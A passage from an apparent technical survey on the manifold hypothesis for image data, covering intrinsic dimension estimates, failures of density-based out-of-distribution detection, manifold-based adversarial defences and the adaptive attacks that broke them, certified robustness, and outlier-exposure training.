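Estimates also depend on the method. Three other methods put the dimension of CIFAR-10 at 7, 11 and 96. Pope and colleagues distrust these methods because the methods gave wrong answers for the generated dog pictures, whose dimension was known. Salvatore and colleagues measured photographs of scenes such as bedrooms in two ways. The nearest-neighbour estimate was about 45, but the participation ratio was about 20, because it gives little weight to directions in which the images vary only slightly.

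These figures are all far below the number of pixels, so photographs probably vary mostly in relatively few directions. But knowing the surface's dimension is not enough to measure how far an image is from it. One also has to know where the surface is and how thick the shell around it is.

### What diffusion models reveal about the surface

Diffusion models might make it possible to locate the data manifold. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, which teaches it the direction in which the density rises fastest at any noisy image. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) prove that this direction points straight at the manifold when the image is close to it and the noise is small enough. To estimate the manifold's dimension, they add a little noise to an image many times and record the direction the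 model gives each time. These directions span the space perpendicular to the manifold, so the manifold's dimension is the number of pixel values minus the number of independent directions.

The method worked well on artificial data in 100 dimensions. It estimated 11 dimensions for a 10-dimensional sphere and 51 for a 50-dimensional sphere. For a curve that winds through all 100 dimensions, it correctly estimated 1, while a method that fits flat spaces estimated 98.

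On images, every direction has some strength, so one needs a cut-off for which directions count. Kamkari and colleagues found no cut-off that worked for all datasets. They also report that Stanczuk and colleagues' method gives very different dimensions for images than older estimators do. They therefore set each dataset's cut-off to match an estimate from neighbouring training images, so their dimensions again depend on how densely the images cover the surface.

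### Several surfaces instead of one

Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, propose that image datasets lie on several separate surfaces with different dimensions, so images of dogs and aeroplanes may not share a surface. To look for gaps between the surfaces, they used generators that map random numbers continuously to images. They prove that such a generator always produces a connected set of images, so it can't leave a gap between, say, images of 2s and images of 8s. If there are gaps, a separate generator for each class should do better than a single generator with the same computing budget.

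Brown and colleagues compared generated images with real ones using the FID score, which is lower when the two sets have more similar features. On CIFAR-10, the single generator scored 146.7, the class-by-class generators 133.3, and generators trained on random subsets 154.7, so having more generators didn't help by itself. Digits and clothing gave similar results, but on house numbers, random subsets did slightly better than classes. On CIFAR-100, splitting by class raised the score from 145.0 to 209.9, which they attribute to the small number of images per class. Splitting the dataset into clusters instead lowered the score to 134.3.

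The experiment is stronger evidence that the images form clumps than that the space between the clumps is empty, since a single generator would also struggle with a region that contains very few images. Brown and colleagues found that the estimated dimension varied widely between classes on every dataset except house numbers. They used the same estimator as Pope and colleagues, which tends to underestimate the dimension. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) still cites these results as the evidence for a union of surfaces.

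If there are several surfaces, distance also depends on which ones we include. For example, a photograph of an aeroplane is on the manifold of natural photographs but not on the manifold of pet photographs.

### High density for the wrong images

Density seems to avoid these problems, because one can estimate it without finding a surface. A detector would then reject any image whose density under the training distribution is too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea with Glow and found that it unexpectedly assigned higher density to images of house numbers than to the kind of images it was trained on. Glow is a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible steps that turns an image into simple noise. The image's density is the density of that noise, corrected for how much the steps stretch or squeeze the space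 around the image.

Nalisnick and colleagues report densities in bits per value, where a lower figure means a higher density. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, new CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and images of house numbers averaged 2.39. Over 3,072 values the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number has about 10⁹⁹⁴ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image. Images with a single constant value had the highest density of all, at 0.59. Two other kinds of generative model also assigned higher density to house numbers, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. Glow trained on house numbers does not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

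A perfect model can produce the same result. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in the training data follows an independent bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density of an input x is then a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, where ‖x‖ is its distance from 0. The density is highest at 0, but ‖x‖² averages 3,072, so training inputs lie about 55 from 0. Now take other data with the same mean and a quarter of the variance. Their squared distance from 0 averages 768, so their average log density is higher by

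(3,072 − 768) / 2 = 1,152 nats

A nat is a unit of natural logarithm, so adding one nat to the log density multiplies the density by about 2.72. The log density of the training inputs has a standard deviation of only 39 nats. If a detector rejects inputs below a density threshold, lowering that threshold would therefore make it accept practically all of the new inputs before it accepted any training input, even though the density model is exactly right.

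Nalisnick and colleagues explain the house numbers in the same way. These images have nearly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less, so they "sit inside" it. Making any image greyer also raised its density. But when an independent bell curve is fitted to each CIFAR-10 pixel value, house numbers score only about 270 nats higher than CIFAR-10 images, while under Glow they score about 2,290 nats higher. Most of Glow's gap must therefore come from what it learned about how pixels relate to each other, rather than from the difference in variance.

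According to Kamkari and colleagues, Kirichenko and colleagues showed in 2020 that the design of normalizing flows makes them concentrate on fine local detail and on correlations between nearby pixels. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar in photographs of any subject, especially in smooth ones. A flow can therefore learn to predict a pixel from its neighbours without learning anything about dogs or trucks, and it will then predict the pixels in a smooth image of a house number very easily.

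### Typical inputs

A detector could reject inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. The group that discovered the puzzle proposed such a test, called a typicality test, in 2019. It accepts inputs whose log density is close to the training average. In the example with bell curves, the inputs with a quarter of the variance have log densities 1,152 nats above the training average, or about 29 standard deviations, so the test rejects them all. It also rejects the point of highest density.

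The theory behind the test concerns large batches of inputs, but a detector usually has to judge one image at a time. A single input can have a typical density and still look nothing like the training data. In the same example, an input with one value of 55.4 and 3,071 zeros is as far from 0 as a typical training input, so its density is also typical.

Li and colleagues add that what counts as typical depends on which property one examines. The average of an input's 3,072 values is close to 0 for training inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.018. An input whose values are all 0 therefore has a typical average, but it is extremely unusual in its distance from 0, which is normally about 55.4. An input whose values are all 1 lies at that usual distance, but its average is 55 standard deviations too high. One could test both properties, but there are countless others, and the training data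 don't determine which ones matter.

### Density changes with the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) make a more general objection in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. The same images can be recorded in many ways without losing information, and each way gives them different densities. Suppose a pixel's brightness x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so a pixel at 0.1 has density 0.2 and one at 0.5 has density 1. If the camera stores x² instead, the density becomes 2x divided by the rate of change of x², which is also 2x, so every pixel has density 1. If it stores x⁴, the density becomes 2x/(4x³), which reverses the original ranking by giving the darker pixel a density of 50 and the brighter one a density of 2.

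Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for almost any distribution and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, a continuous, invertible change of coordinates can make every input's density equal to its score. They also show that, even when a detector is designed for one fixed distribution, such as a bell curve, a change of coordinates in two or more dimensions can swap the densities of a normal input and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The typicality test fails in the same way because it also depends on density.

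They argue that whether an image is abnormal, like its correct label, should not depend on how the image is stored. Defenders of density can reply that nobody stores images in coordinates designed to fool a detector. The proofs show that even a perfect density model cannot by itself guarantee that abnormal images are detected, but they do not show that density in ordinary pixel values must fail. Glow's results show that density in pixel values does fail in some cases.

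A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. Meinke and Hein's weighted average has this advantage because it depends on the ratio of p(x|in) to p(x|out). But using a ratio requires choosing the second distribution. Pixel distance also depends on the coordinates, since storing x⁴ instead of x changes which images are close together.

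### Better density models that detect worse

Li and colleagues show that a better model needn't reduce these failures, which suggests that they don't come only from imperfect models. In their example, the training data is centred on 0 and the OOD data on 2. The most accurate model, a bell curve centred on 0, gives an AUROC of 0.86, because it also assigns low density to training points far to the left, where OOD points hardly ever fall. Moving the model's centre farther to the left makes it describe the training data very badly, but the AUROC rises towards 0.92. This is because the model then in effect ranks points from left to right, which is the best way to separate the two groups.

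The same thing happened with real data. Li and colleagues fitted a density model to the features of an ImageNet network, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with a trivial one. As they did so, the model described familiar images less well but became steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. They also trained normalizing flows of several sizes on photographs of faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The least accurate flows detected these images poorly, but beyond a certain point greater accuracy made detection worse. A large diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected nature photographs fairly well but failed completely to detect textures. It could often reconstruct the textures from noisy versions, even though it had never trained on them.

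One problem is that a density model captures details irrelevant to the shift one wants to detect. Suppose half of the training images show 1,000 breeds of dog and the other half show ten breeds of cat, with breeds equally common within each species. A model that learns how common each breed is would make every dog look 100 times more unusual than every cat. For detecting aeroplanes, it would be better to model only "dog" and "cat", but choosing those categories relies on knowing what the detector should find.

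These results show that a model's fit to the training data is a poor guide to how well it will detect other kinds of data, but they don't show that accuracy generally harms detection.

### Likelihood ratios and dimension

Several methods fix the best-known failures. A likelihood ratio divides the density under the main model by the density under a background model that captures what most images have in common. If smooth images are easy for both models to predict, the division cancels their advantage in density. Another method adjusts the density for how much an ordinary image-compression program can shrink the image.

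Kamkari and colleagues instead combine density with dimension. They argue that house numbers, like the thread in the earlier example, occupy a region with fewer dimensions than the training images and almost no volume, so the model can give them high density but rarely generate them. This also explains why the effect works in only one direction. If the unfamiliar images had more dimensions than the training images, high density would come with a large volume, and the model would generate such images often.

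Their detector therefore accepts an image only if both its density and its estimated local dimension are high. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the directions in which a small change to the noise noticeably changes the image. For a diffusion model, they adapt Stanczuk and colleagues' method.

The table gives the measured AUROC. Each column heading names the training images first and the unfamiliar images second. The last row is for a model designed for detection, with lower image quality as a result.

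| Score | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, faces | Clothing, digits | House numbers, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, density | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.073 | 0.987 |
| Flow, likelihood ratio | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Flow, compression correction | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.939 | 0.771 |
| Flow, density and dimension | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.951 | 0.987 |
| Diffusion, density | 0.064 | 0.360 | 0.240 | 0.996 |
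| Diffusion, likelihood ratio | 0.829 | 0.553 | 0.781 | 0.326 |
| Diffusion, density and dimension | 0.944 | 0.648 | 0.912 | 0.996 |
| Normalized autoencoder | 0.919 | 0.887 | 0.995 | 0.948 |

Density alone ranks CIFAR-10 and house numbers almost entirely backwards, and adding dimension makes the ranking good. Unlike the ratios and the compression correction, adding dimension does this without worsening results in the last column, an easy case where density alone already works. Kamkari and colleagues suspect that the other corrections work well only in the cases they were designed for. Their diffusion ratio adapts someone else's method to a different kind of model, so the original may do better.

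The AUROC for density and dimension is somewhat inflated because it uses the best pair of thresholds at each error rate, and finding that pair requires OOD images. The method also still does poorly on faces, with an AUROC of about 0.65, compared with 0.887 for the model designed for detection.

The explanation also assumes that familiar and unfamiliar images lie on surfaces that don't overlap. Kamkari and colleagues find this extremely plausible for CIFAR-10 and house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical, because even slight random noise gives every possible image some density under both distributions. The disagreement matters less in practice than in theory, since the noise would almost never turn a truck into a house number. It matters more for foxes and dogs, whose surfaces may come very close or even meet.

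The exact dimension of a surface, unlike density, doesn't change under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates. But Kamkari and colleagues' estimate of dimension counts only directions above a cut-off, and stretching the coordinates can move a direction across it. Their score combines this estimate with density, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection still applies.

### What would settle the matter

Researchers could test whether photographs have only a few dozen dimensions by repeating the estimates on ever larger collections of the same kind of image. If the estimates levelled off, they would probably be close to the true dimension at that scale, but if they kept rising, they would mainly reflect a shortage of images. Researchers should also test the same estimators on generated images with a known dimension in the hundreds, using collections no larger than CIFAR-10.

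A density-based measure needs a different test, in which researchers would fix the score, the thresholds and any background model before seeing the OOD images. They would then try unfamiliar images that are simpler than the training data, about as complex, and more complex. They would also re-encode all the images, for example by squaring the brightness values, retrain the models and check whether the same images still counted as far away. A score that passed would be a usable measure of distance for those kinds of image, though Le Lan and Dinh's proofs rule out a guarantee that it would work for every possible encoding.

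## Whether defences built on the manifold assumption work

If adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, a program that can locate the manifold should be able to detect them or move them back onto it. Researchers have tested this prediction many times since 2017. These tests are harder to pass than tests with aeroplanes or sketches, because an attacker who altered the dog photograph can alter it again in response to the defence.

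### Detectors that use density and local dimension

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assume outright that adversarial examples don't lie on the manifold. In their picture, an attack moves a dog photograph away from the dogs and towards the cats, but not all the way. Their first detector therefore measures how close an image is to the training images of the class that the network predicted. It uses the features φ(x) from the network's last hidden layer:

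density(x) = the average over training images xᵢ of exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

The number σ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. Suppose σ = 1 and there are two training images of cats. A new cat image at distances 0.5 and 1 from them scores 0.57, while an altered dog image at distances 2 and 2.5 scores 0.01.

The second detector is for images that end up close to the wrong class. It runs the network 50 times, each time switching off a random half of the units in some layers, and measures how much the predictions vary. Together the two detectors reached an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST digits, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on house numbers.

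The images the detectors had to accept included some with random noise as large as the adversarial changes. Such noise also moves an image off the manifold of natural photographs, so the detectors must have responded to something other than distance from the manifold. Most likely, attacks shift the network's features much more than noise does.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) argue in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that density can miss adversarial examples. In their illustration, a normal point and an adversarial one have the same number of neighbours and the same density, but the local dimension is about 1.5 at the normal point and 4.4 at the adversarial one. They expect this difference because a normal image's neighbours lie along one surface, while an adversarial example has neighbours on several surfaces, which together span more directions.

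Their detector estimates the local dimension in every layer of the network, using almost the same nearest-neighbour formula that Pope and colleagues later applied to whole datasets. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to nearly 1 across five attacks, and it outperformed Feinman and colleagues' detectors on all of them. But the local dimension distinguished adversarial examples only in the network's last layers, not in the pixels. The pixel result is weak evidence against the manifold explanation, since the detector compared each image with only 100 others, far too few to measure dimension among pixels.

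### What happened when the attacker knew about the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-examined ten detectors from seven papers, including the two proposed by Feinman and colleagues. An attacker with full knowledge of a detector could evade it in all ten cases.

The density detector failed on CIFAR-10 even when the attacker made no attempt to evade it. With a stronger attack than those in the original tests, 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density than the photographs they came from. On MNIST the detector worked until the attacker tried to evade it. To do so, the attacker had to change the images more, by an average straight-line distance of 3.81 instead of 2.05, which people could begin to notice.

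The detector that randomly switches units off was the hardest to defeat. It caught 95% of CIFAR-10 adversarial examples when the attacker was unaware of it, but an attacker who knew about it succeeded 98% of the time. That attacker had to make changes to the images about five times larger, though they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner attribute the detector's resistance to its randomness, since an attack has to work for many versions of the network at once.

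Another defence, a detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel, tested the manifold assumption more directly by looking for changes in directions along which the training images hardly vary. It worked on MNIST, but only because the pixels at the border of a digit image are nearly always 0 and ordinary attacks change them slightly. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no difference between adversarial and ordinary images in these directions.

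The other defence discarded those directions and kept only the ones in which the digits vary most, so changes in the discarded directions had no effect. A convolutional network with this defence was as easy to fool as one without it. Removing the off-manifold directions therefore did not eliminate adversarial examples, at least when the manifold was approximated as flat.

The local-dimension detector failed in later tests, though it had seemed stronger because Ma and colleagues had tried to evade it themselves and failed on at least 95.7% of images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that the detector missed adversarial examples that the network classified with high confidence, even when the attacker made no attempt to evade it. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) showed that it also failed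 on adversarial examples made with a different network.

A plausible reason is that the first tests used examples that had only just crossed the class boundary. In the last layers, such an image lies between two classes and has neighbours from both, whereas an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat lies among the cat images, where its neighbours look normal. The detector may therefore have measured closeness to the boundary more than distance from the manifold. Ma and colleagues had presented the detector as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a complete defence.

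These failures all happen because an attack needs only one image within the allowed distance that the network misclassifies and the detector accepts. A detector that rejects 99 of every 100 errors near a photograph may have an excellent AUROC, but an attacker who knows the detector can search for the errors it accepts. Researchers therefore now expect an adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Even an adaptive evaluation can mislead, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no such image exists.

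### MagNet and learned repair

Meng and Chen combined detection with repair in *MagNet* (2017). They trained autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images, on normal images only, so that the reconstructions would stay close to the manifold. If an image differs too much from its reconstruction, MagNet rejects it. Otherwise, the classifier receives the reconstruction instead of the image. MagNet should therefore reject images far from the manifold and repair those slightly off it.

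MagNet repairs an input with an autoencoder picked at random, and Meng and Chen claimed only that it protects against attackers who know the classifier but not the autoencoders. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained their own autoencoders and found that adversarial examples that fooled these also fooled MagNet, because autoencoders trained on similar data had similar weaknesses. The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST digits and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-10, the average change needed rose only from 0.30 without MagNet to 0.45 with it.

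The same paper shows that APE-GAN, a related defence that trains a network to turn adversarial examples back into normal images, can instead move them further from the originals. The average distance between Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples and the original images was 4.3 before the repair and 5.8 after it. The repair network was itself vulnerable to adversarial examples.

### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

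Song and colleagues' *PixelDefend* (2017) searches for a more probable image close to the one it receives, using a generative model that predicts each pixel value from the values before it. It replaces each value in turn with the most probable one within a fixed limit of the original. If a value is 100 and the limit is 8, it chooses the most probable value from 92 to 108. The result only approximates the most probable image in the permitted range, because each choice affects the predictions for later pixels.

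Even a perfect search might not restore the right image, because the images with the highest density are often unusually smooth. PixelDefend still appeared to work, as Song and colleagues reported that it gave an ordinary classifier 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images altered by up to 8/255. Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced this to 9%, for a classifier that scored 95% on unaltered images.

Most attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how each pixel should change to increase the classifier's error. PixelDefend's long chain of steps makes the gradient very hard to compute, and Song and colleagues had dismissed attacks on the whole system as impractical. Their evaluation was too weak, because an approximate gradient was good enough for an attack. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases like this, where a defence makes errors harder to find without removing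 them. They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They defeated six of these completely and one partly.

Adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data, does not rely on the manifold assumption. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust.

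Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of a weak evaluation. An attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed, since it could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty. Random guessing also should not find errors that a gradient-based search has missed.

Samangouei and colleagues' *Defense-GAN* (2018) comes closest to a literal projection onto a manifold. A generator G, trained on normal images, turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The images it can produce form a surface, which stands in for the data manifold. Given an input x, the defence searches for the z that minimises

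‖G(z) − x‖²

and classifies G(z) instead of x. It runs the search from several random starting points, because a single search can stop at a poor match.

Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples on the surface of images that Defense-GAN's generator can produce. These examples were close to real digits but misclassified. A perfect projection onto the surface would leave them unchanged, so in principle the defence has an accuracy of 0%. In practice it kept 55% accuracy on MNIST, because its search for the nearest image on the surface is imperfect and sometimes changes an image that is already there.

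### Adding noise and removing it

More recent defences use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known one, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It adds a chosen amount of random noise to the input, removes the noise with a diffusion model and classifies the result. The noise should drown out the attacker's change, and the diffusion model should then restore a natural image.

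Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images converge as the noise grows. A single pair of images shows how much noise this takes. Suppose an attack changes every value of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255, which moves it a distance of 1.74. Both versions then receive independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Someone who knew both versions could tell which one a noisy image came from with a probability of at most

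Φ(1.74 / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 the probability is over 0.999, with σ = 1 it is 0.81, and only with σ = 5 does it fall to 0.57, close to guessing. By then the noise has long since buried the dog. At usable noise levels, the defence therefore can't rely on the two versions becoming indistinguishable. It relies on the diffusion model to treat the attacker's change as noise and not as part of the picture, which is again the manifold assumption.

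Lee and Kim describe the resulting trade-off in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023). Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much removes the content of the image. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, illustrate the second problem with one-dimensional data that cluster around 1 and −1. If noise pushes an input from 1 to below 0, the denoising step moves it to the wrong cluster, where it looks like a natural example of the wrong class. This happens 2% of the time when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 16% of the time when the standard deviation is 1.

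DiffPure at first seemed far better than its predecessors. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, but later experiments showed that such gains were overestimated. *DiffAttack* (2023) explains that earlier attacks failed because the many denoising steps take up too much memory and make gradients vanish or explode, and because the added noise makes each run different. *ADBM* (2024) reports an evaluation that computed the full gradient and averaged it over many random runs, in which DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 41% to 46%, depending on how it removed the noise. It still classified 85% to 94% of unaltered images correctly.

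An attacker who also knew the random numbers could reduce accuracy further. In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) cite tests in which randomised purifiers lost most of their accuracy under such attacks. They accept that this setting may be less realistic, but value it because it gives a lower bound on robustness, and they propose a purifier without randomness. If the defender can keep the random numbers unpredictable, the figures of 41% to 46% are the fairer measure.

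Purification has continued to improve. *NADD* adds more noise than earlier methods but keeps the image at a controlled distance from the input while removing the noise. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, it reached 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack, about two percentage points above the previous best purifier. It takes about 1 second per image, compared with 47 seconds for the previous best.

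Nguyen and colleagues say their result also beats the record for adversarial training. But since 2023, RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such tests, has listed large adversarially trained networks with almost 60% accuracy on ImageNet at the same limit, and over 70% on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in size, but it doesn't suggest that purification has overtaken adversarial training.

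How well purifiers work also depends on how the attacker changed the image, which shouldn't matter if purifiers simply move images back to the manifold. In *NAPPure*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested traffic-sign images that an attacker had blurred, partly covered or distorted. Standard purification reached an average accuracy of 43.2%, while a method that also estimated the blur, patch or distortion reached 70.8%. They suggest that such changes move an image so far that natural images of several classes are about equally plausible repairs. If so, even a perfect model of the manifold would not be enough to identify the right one.

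Different purifiers often fail on the same images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, made adversarial examples against one diffusion purifier and tried them on others, including simple blurring and image compression. With changes of up to 4/255, these examples succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. All the purifiers fed the same classifier, which may explain part of the overlap. Wang and colleagues argue that it can't explain all of it, because examples made against weak purifiers transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers.

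### A guarantee that needs no manifold

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini and colleagues also add noise, remove it with a diffusion model and classify the result. But they repeat this with many random noise samples and take a majority vote. A technique called randomised smoothing then lets them prove that no small change to the input can alter the answer.

Suppose the winning class receives a share p of the votes when the noise has standard deviation σ. A change of length r shifts the bell curve from which the noisy images come. The old and new curves overlap, so the share can't fall below

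Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The class keeps its majority as long as this is more than one half, which is the case for every r < σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the answer is safe against any change shorter than 0.58. A change of length 0.5 could reduce the winning share to 0.63 but no further. In practice one estimates p from a limited number of votes, so the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability, such as 99.9%.

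The guarantee's validity depends only on the noise, not on where images lie. Knowledge of the manifold makes the defence more useful. A bad diffusion model would produce blurred or wrong images, which would lower p and shrink the guaranteed distance, but the guarantee would still be true.

Carlini and colleagues guaranteed correct answers on 71% of ImageNet test images for changes of length up to 0.5. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 is a change of length about 6.1, so the guarantee doesn't cover the attacks in the ImageNet comparison above.

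### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that, if one ignores computing time, a detector that catches images altered by up to a given distance can be turned into a classifier that correctly labels images altered by up to half that distance.

The theorem concerns a classifier that can reject inputs. The classifier is robust on an image up to distance ε if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within ε. If it is not robust at this distance on a share β of images, one can use it to build a classifier that never rejects inputs and fails to be robust up to distance ε/2 on at most a share β of images.

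The new classifier uses the detector's label whenever the detector accepts the input. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the input for an image that the detector accepts and uses that image's label. To see why this works, take a photograph on which the detector is robust and an altered version at most ε/2 away:

- The search can't come up empty, because the original photograph is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it.
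- Any image that the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector, having accepted it, must have labelled it correctly.

Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 into a detector that is robust up to ε by rejecting every input that has an image within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently. If an altered image is within ε of the original, some point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels that point correctly, so the detector either rejects the altered image or gives it the correct label too.

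The construction resembles purification, since it replaces a suspicious image with a nearby one that the detector accepts. A good enough detector would therefore make a good purifier, if one could search for that nearby image. For a neural network, the search is generally intractable, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier. Robust detectors could still be feasible even if equally robust classifiers would take too long to run. Tramèr doubts that this explains the published results, because the construction needs no extra training data and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power.

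Tramèr uses the theorem to check published claims. For 12 of 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. Ma and colleagues' results implied at least 99% accuracy on MNIST at a distance where the best classifier reached 72%. Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results implied at least 43%, while the best classifier reached 36%. One MNIST detector supposedly kept at least 74% accuracy against changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. Changes that large would often let an attacker replace the digit with a real one from another class, which no detector should reject.

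Such a comparison can't prove a claim false, since a detector might be a real breakthrough. But results with proofs fit the theorem closely. A detector with a guarantee reached 37% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255, and a classifier with a guarantee reached 39% for changes half that size.

The theorem concerns small changes to images that have a correct label, so it doesn't apply to the aeroplane, which may be far from every pet photograph and has no correct label to recover. Detecting unfamiliar objects could therefore be much easier than detecting attacks.

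### What a broken defence says about the hypothesis

A defence built on the manifold assumption works only if adversarial examples lie off the manifold, its model of the manifold is accurate, the point on the manifold nearest the input belongs to the right class, and the classifier is correct at that point. If the defence breaks, any of these conditions could have failed.

APE-GAN failed because its model moved images farther from the originals. Defense-GAN is harder to judge. The adversarial examples on its generator's surface may lie on the data manifold, in which case the hypothesis is incomplete. They may instead be images that no person would write and that the generator produces by mistake, which would make it a poor substitute for the manifold. The blurred traffic signs suggest that the nearest point on the manifold may belong to another class.

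The successes are also ambiguous evidence for the manifold assumption. The detector that switches units off was strong because of its randomness, PixelDefend's 46% accuracy came from a weak evaluation, and randomised smoothing works whether or not the images lie near a manifold.

Results are clearer on artificial data with a known manifold, but they differ between datasets. On Kindermans and Staats's drawings of curves, attacks confined to the manifold did little damage while pixel attacks did a great deal, so a program that returned each altered drawing to the right curve would undo nearly all the damage. On Gilmer and colleagues' spheres, the same approach would have no effect, because their attack never left the sphere.

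For photographs, the available models of the manifold are too coarse to show whether adversarial examples lie on or off it. For example, the reconstructions from Shamir and colleagues' autoencoder were much farther from the original photographs than successful adversarial examples were. A defence that uses such a model can fail even if every adversarial example lies off the true manifold.

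## What training for low confidence achieves and what it costs

One can train a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on unfamiliar inputs instead of moving those inputs back towards the data. This requires examples of inputs that should receive low confidence, but no model of the manifold. However, the classifier may also lose confidence on inputs it should still recognise. For example, a cat-dog classifier that has learned to split its probability evenly on aeroplanes may do the same on pencil sketches of dogs.

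### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed two ways to do this. The simpler one, called CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), fills half of each training batch with noise images and minimises

average over training images of −log p(correct class) + λ × average over noise images of log(confidence)

The term before the plus sign is the usual classification loss. With λ = 1, a noise image classified with a confidence of 0.9 adds −0.11 to the total and one classified with a confidence of 0.1 adds −2.30, so training pushes confidence on noise towards its minimum.

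CEDA lowers confidence only at the noise images it happens to draw, and confidence can stay high right next to them. ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training) therefore searches around each noise image, changing each value by at most 0.3, for the point where confidence is highest, and lowers the confidence there. The table shows average confidence for CIFAR-10 classifiers:

| Input | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
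|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Optimised noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Adversarial examples | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Both methods remove the high confidence on noise, but only ACET also removes it on optimised noise. Neither reduces accuracy on ordinary images. The test error was 8.87% with ordinary training, 8.87% with CEDA and 8.44% with ACET.

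The lower confidence on adversarial examples is surprising, because ACET trains only on noise. The AUROC for telling adversarial examples from ordinary images rose from 0.034 to 0.512, but that is about chance, so low confidence still can't serve as a warning.

The methods barely help with photographs of unfamiliar objects. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the network also accepted 71.5% of CIFAR-100 images after ordinary training and 71.1% after ACET. A network can meet the added training objective by learning to recognise noise, which doesn't help it tell a fox from a dog.

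The theorem about ReLU networks also applies to networks trained with ACET. Multiplying a noise image by a large enough number still produced 99.9% confidence, although the median factor required rose from 8.1 to 45.3. The improvement is more useful for valid images. When the multiplied images were clipped to the valid range, the share with over 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For a classifier of house numbers, half of the clipped images still exceeded 95%.

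### Training on real images of other things

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used real images instead of noise. They took a trained classifier and continued its training for ten passes through the data, adding a penalty on a large collection of unrelated images, the outliers. For each outlier the penalty is

−(1/K) × the sum over all K classes of log p(class)

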